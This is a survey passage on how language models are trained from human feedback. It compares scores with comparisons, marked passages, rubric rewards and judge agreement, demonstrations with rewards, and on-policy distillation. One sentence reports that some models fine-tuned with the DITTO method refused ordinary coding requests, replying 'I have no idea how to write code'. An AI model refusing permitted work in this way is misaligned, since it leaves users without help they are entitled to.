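| Written critique | "The yolk will be hard after 12 minutes" |
| Corrected output | "Boil it for 6 minutes, then cool it under cold water" |

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe the basic trade-off between comparing outputs and scoring them. People find it natural to say which of two outputs is better, but a comparison conveys less information than a score. Scores are harder to collect because someone scoring a single answer has nothing to compare it with and has to use the scale consistently from one day to the next. Training on scores is simple, because the reward model just learns to predict the number.

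Thumbs up and down are scores with two values. Chatbot users can give them while they use the product, and some training methods accept them without needing pairs of outputs. The image generator Midjourney also collects comparisons during use, by offering several pictures and recording which one the user selects.

Some developers ask raters how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". An even number of steps, such as eight, rules out ties. But when developers train the reward model, they commonly use only which answer was preferred, so "much better" counts the same as "slightly better".

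A written critique contains more information than a score, but a reward model can't learn from it directly. A developer can have a language model rewrite the answer to address the criticism, and then record the new version as better than the old one.

A corrected output combines features of a reward and a label. The corrected text is a demonstration, and the change implies a judgement that the new version is better than the old. Most of the words still come from the model, so the correction contains less of the evaluator's personal style than an answer written from scratch. Like any demonstration, though, it may contain facts that the model doesn't know. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, note that direct editing by experts takes a lot of concentration and is difficult to do on a large scale.

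### Ratings against comparisons

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether scores and comparisons measure the same thing. If they do, an answer that scored 5 should usually win a comparison with one that scored 4. People scored single answers by Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, from 1 to 7. Separately, people compared pairs of the same answers, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons and checked whether these matched the comparisons people had made directly.

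The two methods agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner. In another 14.2%, the methods produced opposite winners. Ties were especially common among the scores, because about 80% of the answers scored above the middle of the scale and the two answers in a pair often got the same score.

The scores and comparisons agreed more often when ties were left out, but they still picked different winners about a third of the time. Across all pairs, including ties, they matched 40.6% of the time. That is not far above the 33% expected if the two were unrelated but had the same share of ties and wins.

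Some of the mismatch between scores and comparisons is ordinary disagreement between people. A fourth person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie. But the evaluators' explanations suggest that it also matters whether people are asked to score or compare. In one case, people who compared two answers preferred the one with more information and found the other dull, while people who scored the preferred answer marked it down for being too dense.

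The choice between scores and comparisons also affected training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers by Alpaca. People then compared the chosen answers with those of DaVinci-003, a stronger model. Ordinary Alpaca answers won 33.9% of these comparisons, those picked by the score-trained reward model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained one won 45.1%. When people scored the answers instead, the comparison-trained model's advantage disappeared, and the two reward models improved on Alpaca by 5.0 and 4.3 points. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much the training helped. However, the judgements used to train both reward models came from GPT-3.5, so the experiment is weaker evidence about training on human judgements.

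### Thirty-six more seconds

An evaluator who compares two long answers has to read both closely and will notice particular mistakes, but these go unrecorded if the evaluator only picks the better answer. CH-Wang and colleagues asked evaluators to choose the better answer, mark the passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons from a list. The questions were difficult, and the answers drew on a long source document. Choosing the better answer alone took 419 seconds, and the full procedure took 455 seconds, or 9% longer.

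On average, people marked 4.7 disliked passages in each answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the answer, then fixed these passages one at a time, from left to right. The researchers treated each new version as better than the one before it. With two answers and the original comparison, one sitting gave an average of 1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 training pairs. The two versions before and after a fix differ in one respect, whereas the winner of an ordinary comparison may be better in some ways and worse in others.

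The researchers trained the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model, using methods that raise the probability of the better text relative to the worse one. Four people then compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new questions. The table shows the models' Elo scores, which are Bradley-Terry rewards rescaled so that a reward difference of 1 equals about 174 points.

| Training data | Elo score |
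|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 |
| Original answer and first fix | 1525 |
| Original answer and final version | 1612 |
| Every fix as its own pair | 1634 |

The best model led the one trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which means people would prefer its answers about 73% of the time. The margin of error is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Most of the improvement came from having a fully revised answer. The additional pairs from the steps in between added only 22 points, which could be chance. Ten pairs from one sitting are therefore worth more than one pair, but far less than ten times as much.

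Evaluators hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because nobody had asked the evaluators to find every flaw, and they may well agree with marks they didn't make themselves. The experiment covered only 277 marked answers and one small model.

### Describing a good answer

People can compare, mark or correct outputs that already exist, but they can also state in advance what they want and let a model do the judging. Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which people wrote a list of principles and a language model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle from the list. Those principles applied to every question, whereas a rubric usually applies to only one.

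In an example from Lambert, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, with a short account of what is mysterious about each. It also has softer criteria, such as clear and engaging language. The rubric's author only has to describe a good output, and can do so without being able to name five such artefacts.

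*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics back to school and university grading. Some rubrics have a mark for each aspect of quality, such as accuracy or style. Others list small yes-or-no criteria for whether an answer does something, not how well it does it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned criteria of the second kind into a reward. A judge model checks each criterion j and returns c_j = 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With a weight w_j for each criterion, the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

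r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric has seven criteria, with weights that add up to 5.3. Using the correct formula and recommending about 150 units are essential (1.0 each), three other criteria are important (0.7 each), one is optional (0.3), and one concerns a common mistake (0.9).

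An answer that recommends all 780 units could still meet the criteria for the formula, the patient's data and the interpretation of the blood test. Its reward would be (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 5.3, or 0.38. An answer that only advised the user to ask a doctor would meet none of the criteria and get 0. With a weighted sum, correct details can make up for a dangerous recommendation.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10, which worked better than the weighted sum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test that uses rubrics written by doctors. It scored about 35%, compared with 24% for a model trained on scores from a judge without a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "contains correct information", did worse than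 a separate rubric for each question. HealthBench probably favours models trained on rubrics, because it uses them too.

### $29.50 or two cents

Writing and reviewing criteria takes a lot of effort. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors took part. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, about 26 per task, and people wrote and reviewed all of them. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes another benchmark with 9,430 criteria. Software drafted these criteria, but experts still spent more than 400 hours reviewing them, about two and a half minutes per criterion.

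Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, used rubrics to test software that writes medical notes. A clinician looked at three to five notes on the same patient, picked the best and the worst, and wrote criteria that explained the choice. A model then scored both notes three times, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

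A clinician took 17.7 minutes to write a rubric, at a cost of about $29.50, while a model could write one for about $0.02. The researchers applied each rubric to 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions of the software, so a clinician's rubric cost $0.42 per note. That figure would fall further with every new version. But training needs many questions, each with its own rubric. Rubrics for the 20,166 questions in the medical dataset by Gunjal and colleagues would have cost almost $600,000 if clinicians had written them at that rate, and about $400 if a model had.

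Gunjal and colleagues had models write the criteria. When the model was given a reference answer, the trained policy scored 35.9% on HealthBench, about the same as with criteria written by doctors (34.8%). Without a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. The model-written criteria therefore worked best when they were derived from a good output that someone had already produced, so they still depended on a label.

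Shah and colleagues also compared the rankings of notes that different rubrics produced. In their later tests, the rankings from a clinician's rubric and a model's agreed slightly better than those from two clinicians' rubrics. Agreement was modest in both cases, with around 70% of pairs of notes in the same order. In the earlier tests, the clinicians' rubrics had agreed better with each other. Part of the change came from the notes, which had become so good that most scored near the maximum and their order was largely arbitrary.

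### How often judges and experts agree

When a model applies a rubric, its verdicts are useful only if experts would mostly agree with them. Agreement is often high on single criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge model and human annotators gave the same verdict on 89.3% of 664 criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators were two of the researchers, who knew the criteria well. *RAR^2* (2026), which adjusts rubric rewards for how reliable each verdict is, reports more than 95% agreement between its training signal and experts.

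Agreement is lower on which of two complex outputs is better overall. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judge models with three experts on 100 samples. The models' majority vote matched the experts' 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.30. On single criteria, the models were stricter than the experts. They failed nearly every answer that the experts failed, but also failed some that the experts passed, perhaps because they gave no credit for partly meeting a criterion. Training subtracts the average score for each question, so strictness would do no harm if it lowered all the scores equally, but strictness about partial answers lowers some scores more than others.

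Experts also disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by doctors on whether an answer met a criterion. Two doctors agreed about 78% of the time, but they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, because doctors judged that the answer met the criterion in 77% of cases. GPT-4.1, the judge model in HealthBench, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

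Most of this disagreement depends on the particular combination of conversation, answer and criterion, and little of it comes from some doctors being stricter than others or some criteria being more disputed. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but they were no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Developers could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by writing more complete test cases.

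Better wording of the criteria seems to help less. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when a model clarified the wording of rubrics, judge models agreed more with each other but no more with people. A developer who checks a rubric only by comparing several judge models could mistake their increased agreement for an improvement.

The choice of judge model also affects the reward. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B as the judge raised one system's HealthBench score by 6.9 points, and by 11.6 points on the hardest questions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model with five different judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores was no better than using the best judge alone. The researchers got better results than with any single judge when they gave more weight to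 confident verdicts and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

A small model can serve as a judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read verdicts directly from the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model instead of having it write them out. A policy trained with this judge reached a rubric score of 0.643. A policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts reached 0.594, and that judge took 10.7 times as long.

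Applying a rubric is cheap even with a commercial model as the judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for a training run of 50 steps, using a dataset of 402 tasks with about seven expert-curated criteria each. The average score during training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. Outputs improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and facts.

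## Do rewards train better models than demonstrations?

In most published comparisons, models trained with rewards do better than models trained only on demonstrations. But these experiments rarely change only the kind of feedback. A model trained with rewards also learns by a different method and from its own outputs, and it has nearly always trained on demonstrations first. Later experiments vary these factors one or two at a time.

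### Summaries and instructions

The best-known early result comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI fine-tuned models on demonstrations, which were about 123,000 short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. It also collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and used that model for reinforcement learning. People preferred summaries from a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, fine-tuned only on demonstrations, 43% of the time.

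The reward-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained some of the difference. For the model with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap. After a correction for length, people still preferred that model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time.

This experiment varied more than the type of feedback. The reward-trained models had received extra human feedback, from evaluators whom the researchers trained and monitored, while the demonstrations were whatever summaries Reddit users had written. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model would have done if the same evaluators had written good summaries for it to imitate. Later work on summarising books comes closer to a fair test. There too, once the model had imitated thousands of demonstrations, comparing outputs was a better use of people's time than writing more demonstrations.

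InstructGPT extended the procedure to instructions of all kinds in 2022. OpenAI compared its reward-trained models with models that had stopped after the demonstrations, and the reward-trained models did better at every size. As with the summaries, they had also received more human feedback. The most quoted result is that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That result can't show whether rewards work better than demonstrations, because GPT-3 had trained on neither demonstrations nor comparisons.

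### Two uses for the same comparisons

A developer can also train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, as in the experiment with marked passages. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). This training is offline because the policy learns from a fixed set of outputs, whereas training with a reward model is online because the policy keeps producing new outputs for the reward model to score.

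*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why online training usually works better than offline training. It compares two uses of preference data, not demonstrations with rewards, and all its models had already been trained on demonstrations.

Information theory suggests that the reward model should add no information about people's preferences. Everything it contains about them comes from the comparisons it was trained on, and processing data can lose information but never create it. The policy's new outputs don't add any either, because the reward model scores them instead of a person, and its scores can only reproduce or distort the information in the comparisons.

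Swamy and colleagues turned this into a theorem. A policy can double as a reward model if the reward of an answer is its log-probability, r_π(x, y) = log π(y|x). Let Π be the set of policies that a network can represent, and R(Π) the set of rewards they define in this way. Offline training without a penalty for drifting picks the policy that maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

log σ(r_π(x, y⁺) − r_π(x, y⁻)),

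where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log-probabilities as rewards. Online training first picks the reward r̂ that maximises the same sum over a set of reward models R. It then picks the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] + H(π),

where E is the average over the policy's own outputs and H(π) is the entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. According to the theorem, if R = R(Π) and both methods find the exact maximum, they produce the same policy.

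Both methods maximise the same sum over the same set of rewards, so r̂ is the log-probability under the offline policy. The policy with the highest reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r̂, which is the answer's probability under the offline policy. Online training therefore produces the offline policy.

For example, suppose the only possible answers are A and B, and people prefer A 75% of the time. Offline training gives A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25, because σ(log 0.75 − log 0.25) = 0.75. A reward model learns a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning with the entropy term then makes A three times as probable as B, so the probabilities are again 0.75 and 0.25. A similar theorem covers DPO. It replaces the entropy term with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it also assumes that the network can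 represent the best policies.

In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that online training beat offline training when they repeated the Reddit summarisation task with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the policy and the reward model from the same starting point on the same comparisons, and used DPO for both online and offline training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results, and online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points in tests with different amounts of data. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline training on the same comparisons, without any new human judgements.

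The researchers considered five explanations and found each one insufficient:

- A model's own outputs might be inherently more useful to learn from. But the scores for them come from a reward model trained on the old data, so it is unclear what they could add.
- Offline training might fail to keep the policy close to its starting model. This probably contributes, but the gap remained when both methods used the same penalty.
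- Extra examples might make the search for a good policy easier even if they contain no new information, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier. But nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely helped.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online training still improved the offline policy when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries.
- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar outputs. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation doesn't account for.

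Their own explanation is the generation-verification gap. If good summaries are easier to recognise than to write, the rule for recognising them is simpler than the policy for writing them, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules from less data. In a maze, for example, a model can learn what counts as a good route from just some examples of routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to learn the policy directly it needs examples of the right direction at every junction. Once the reward model has found a simple rule, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies.

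If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, summaries were only two words long, so writing one was hardly more complex than judging one. Online training improved the offline policy by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which scores how many words of a summary also appear, in the same order, in one human summary. A model can predict this score exactly only if it can work out the human summary, which it could then output. Online training gave no improvement, while a second pass of offline training helped slightly.

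These tests are good evidence for the explanation because they could have refuted it and did not. They aren't conclusive, because a two-word limit also leaves less room for a better policy to outperform a worse one, and all the experiments concern summaries by small models. The theory also predicts that the gap closes with enough comparisons, but the gap stayed about the same as the amount of data grew, perhaps because even the full dataset was far too small.

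### New rules for a card game

The dispute about demonstrations and rewards became prominent with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning. One of the paper's tasks is a card game in which the model combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions gave the new values. In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to use "left" and "right".

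All the models started as Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with some supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then trained them further with either more demonstrations or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each method. The table shows the success rate in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | More demonstrations | Rewards |
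|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The pattern was the same when the pictures changed instead of the rules. A model trained on black cards was tested on red ones, and its success rate rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with rewards but fell to 13.7% with more demonstrations.

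The losses from more demonstrations are more striking than the gains from rewards. In the card game, some of the gain depended on letting the model try again during reward training after a program had checked its answer and reported what was wrong. With ten such checks, success under the new rules rose by 6 percentage points, but with only one it rose by half a point.

The reward-trained models also needed demonstrations. When Chu and colleagues skipped the supervised stage in the text version of the card game, every run of reinforcement learning failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program could not score. Too many demonstrations were also a problem, since once a model had overfitted to the old rules, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new ones.

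### Told to write "1", the model writes "up"

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used the same card game, and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their models learned Sokoban from demonstrations with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and then had to use other names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

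As training went on, success with the new names fell almost to zero. To test whether the models could still solve the puzzle, the researchers gave them the new instructions but scored their answers by the old names. Success was then nearly as high as on the original task. The models could still solve the puzzle, but they ignored the instructions, which had been identical in every training example.

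The remedy was to vary the instructions. In each Sokoban example, four random words replaced the names of the moves, and the prompt explained what they meant. Models trained on these examples did much better with unfamiliar names and performed as well or nearly as well on the original task. Varying the values of the face cards had the same effect in the card game. Much of the failure that Chu and colleagues found therefore came from the training examples rather than from supervised learning itself.

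Varied instructions didn't help with harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or a second box. For those, the demonstrations also had to include the reasoning behind each answer. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. But Lin and colleagues got the reasoning from a model they had first trained on each task with rewards, and they kept only its correct answers. So the result shows that a model can learn by imitation what another model has learned from rewards, but not that the developer could have skipped the rewards.

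Other researchers have changed the loss instead of the data. Lin and colleagues describe one such method as a correction to the standard loss. It multiplies the loss for each token by the token's probability, p, which cancels the division by p that gives improbable outputs so much weight in training on labels. MaxRL does the reverse and adds weight to rare successes, but the model produced those successes itself, while someone else wrote the improbable tokens in labels. Another method limits how far a single update can raise a token's probability.

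### Many right answers, some closer than others

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget when trained with rewards and with demonstrations. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. Because a model that learns more might also forget more, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Performance on older tasks hardly changed with rewards but fell substantially with demonstrations. In mathematics, even a small gain from demonstrations came with a sharp loss on older tasks.

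The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point on the new task. The researchers measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log(π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)), where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and the sum covers all outputs y for an input x. It is zero if the two models give every output the same probability. In a small experiment with images of digits, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the training used labels or rewards. For the language models, it explained 71%.

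Reinforcement learning tends to find a policy close to the starting model because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose a question has two correct answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and wrong answers take up the remaining 0.4. Keeping only the correct answers raises their probabilities to 0.83 and 0.17. Of all policies π that are always right, this one is the closest to the starting model π₀ as measured by KL(π‖π₀), at a distance of log(1/0.6), or 0.51. If every demonstration gives the less probable answer, a perfect imitator is also always right but ends up at a distance of log(1/0.1), or 2.3.

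Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy gradient methods with a reward of 0 or 1 converge to whichever always-correct policy is closest to the starting policy. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome.

Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in two ways that might explain this. The model learns from its own outputs, and it also learns from incorrect ones, by making them less probable. To separate the two, the researchers trained models on science questions with four methods:

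| | The model's own outputs | Outputs from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs only | 1–0 Reinforce | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Correct and incorrect outputs | GRPO | SimPO |

Models trained with the two methods that used their own outputs forgot less, and learning from incorrect outputs made little difference. The second finding contradicts another group, which had attributed the advantage to incorrect outputs. 1–0 Reinforce is especially informative because it amounts to sampling answers from the model, using the reward only to discard the wrong ones, and fine-tuning on the rest.

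Demonstrations can therefore cause little forgetting if they are close to what the model would have written. In the experiment with digits, the model could label an even digit with any even digit and an odd digit with any odd digit, so every image had five correct labels. The researchers calculated the mix of correct labels closest to the starting model's answers, and training on labels drawn from that mix caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. People who write demonstrations cannot make this calculation because they don't know the probability the model assigns to each answer. The study's demonstrations for language models in mathematics and science came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so the results don't show how much a model forgets when it imitates people.

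### One answer per question or eight

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning unequal amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning, which used eight attempts per problem, raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning, which used only one correct solution per problem, did as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

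The researchers then used more data for supervised fine-tuning. All the solutions came from either the larger Qwen3-14B or the reward-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found, the fine-tuned model came close to the reward-trained model on the other tasks. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, which brought the total to the number of attempts made in reinforcement learning, let it match the reward-trained model. The model imitated the incorrect solutions just as it did the correct ones, and they may have helped because many of their steps were right. The best mixture, with 90% of the solutions from the reward-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, beat reinforcement learning.

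Larger datasets probably helped by including more unusual solutions. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, most of them rare. Datasets with more solutions per problem covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often on the other tasks.

The source of the solutions mattered as well as their number. With one solution per problem, training on the reward-trained model's solutions led to better results on the other tasks than training on the larger model's. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that examples close to a model's own outputs disturb it less. But as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, most of the data in the best mixture existed only because someone had already trained a model with rewards.

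Some of the measured differences may also reflect the format of the answers more than the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the starting model scored 9.2%, the reward-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most of the last model's output.

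Two other papers also suggest that the training data matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that some earlier comparisons used demonstrations that lacked long reasoning or varied in quality, and that many used small or old models. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data to close the gap in models that process images. Together, these studies make it doubtful that imitation inherently prevents a model from generalising. They don't show that ordinary demonstrations written by people would do as well as rewards, because the best supervised results depended on carefully constructed data.

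### Four emails

A few demonstrations can teach a model a person's writing style better than hundreds of comparisons can. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam et al., 2024) introduces a method for this called DITTO. A user supplies fewer than ten examples, such as emails. The model briefly trains to imitate them and then writes its own versions. DITTO treats every user example as better than every model version, and later versions as better than earlier ones. This produces a large set of comparisons without anyone labeling them, and the model trains on these with DPO. It then writes new versions, and the process repeats.

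In the main test, Mistral 7B learned to imitate 20 authors of emails, blog posts and news articles from seven examples each. GPT-4 judged which of two texts sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, and plain supervised fine-tuning on the same examples won 65% of its own.

Shaikh and colleagues also ran a study with 16 people. Each person wrote or edited four emails as examples, then compared emails generated by different methods without knowing which method had produced each one. The table shows how often each method won.

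| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, with the user's emails as examples | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, with instructions the user wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, with the task only | 27.3% |

DITTO and supervised fine-tuning used the same demonstrations, so the difference in their results comes from the training method and the use of the model's own outputs. In a separate test on emails and blog posts, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model wrote all its outputs at the start of training instead of writing new ones as it trained.

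To compare demonstrations with human judgements, one of the researchers wrote four emails and also judged 500 pairs of outputs. Training on the judgements did not make the model write like the researcher, because neither output in a pair sounded like the researcher's writing. Training the model to imitate the four emails first brought its outputs closer to that style, but the 500 comparisons still did not quite match DITTO. A demonstration can show the model something it would hardly ever have written, which is difficult to do by choosing between its own outputs. This result comes from one person and concerns style, for which that person's own writing is the best evidence.

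The method sometimes made the trained models lose other abilities. Some refused requests to write programs, with answers such as "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the added parameters for such requests solved this problem.

### A teacher that scores every token

In ordinary distillation, a stronger model writes answers and a weaker one imitates them, as it would imitate human demonstrations. In on-policy distillation, the weaker model writes the answers, and the stronger model only calculates the probability it would have given each token. Training moves the weaker model's probabilities towards the stronger model's.

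For example, suppose the learner writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If it gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty for this token is log(0.6/0.01), or about 4.1. The penalty is close to 0 for the words before it, on which the two models roughly agree. A reward for the whole answer would show that something was wrong, while the teacher's probabilities also show where. The learner thus gets feedback on every token, as with demonstrations, but on text it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning.

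Alibaba's 2025 "Qwen3 Technical Report" compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to imitate a stronger model's answers and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

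The comparison leaves out the resources used to train the teacher, which had learned partly from rewards. The method is an efficient way to pass abilities on to smaller models, but it requires a model that is already better at the task, so it can't by itself produce the first model with those abilities.

### New abilities or better odds

The Qwen3 researchers also measured the share of the AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share at 90.0%, although it had made a single attempt much more likely to succeed. On-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%. The difference is only one problem out of 30, but it illustrates a wider dispute about whether rewards teach a model anything new or only make it more reliable at using what it already knows.

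*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

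Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they were trained from did better when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that reward training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while distillation from a stronger model could add new ones. This fits how policy gradients work, since a solution that never appears among the model's attempts can't earn a reward.

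Later work from 2025 challenges this conclusion. A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct, and the reward-trained models then kept their advantage even with many attempts. In a project called ProRL, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model with rewards for much longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt.

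Yuan and colleagues tested whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills. Their model first learned invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time. It then trained with rewards on problems that applied two operations in a row, and afterwards could solve some problems with longer chains. Supervised fine-tuning on the two-operation problems did not have this effect.

Looking at the individual steps of a solution makes these results easier to reconcile. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It would solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any pass@k test to detect. But if it can practise the steps on shorter problems, where it sometimes succeeds and earns a reward, it may raise its success rate on each step to 90%. It would then solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. The rewards only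 made the model more likely to take steps it could already take, but the original model would almost never have produced the complete solution. This can't work if a step depends on something the model has no chance of producing, such as a fact it has never encountered. A demonstration can supply that fact directly.

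## What changes when the output is an agent's course of action?

When an agent works on a task, each action changes what it observes next. Suppose an online shop's software has 3,000 files and a bug that makes customers pay full price when they use a voucher on a sale item. An agent has to find and fix the bug. It can search, open and edit files, and run commands. The job takes about 100 actions, which is realistic. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train agents on such repairs in *SWE-MILE* and report averages of about 80 to 120 actions per task.

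A demonstration of this task records all 100 actions taken by someone who knows how to do it, ideally with the reason for each. For example, the programmer might note that the receipt shows the right voucher but the wrong total, then search for the code that adds up the basket.

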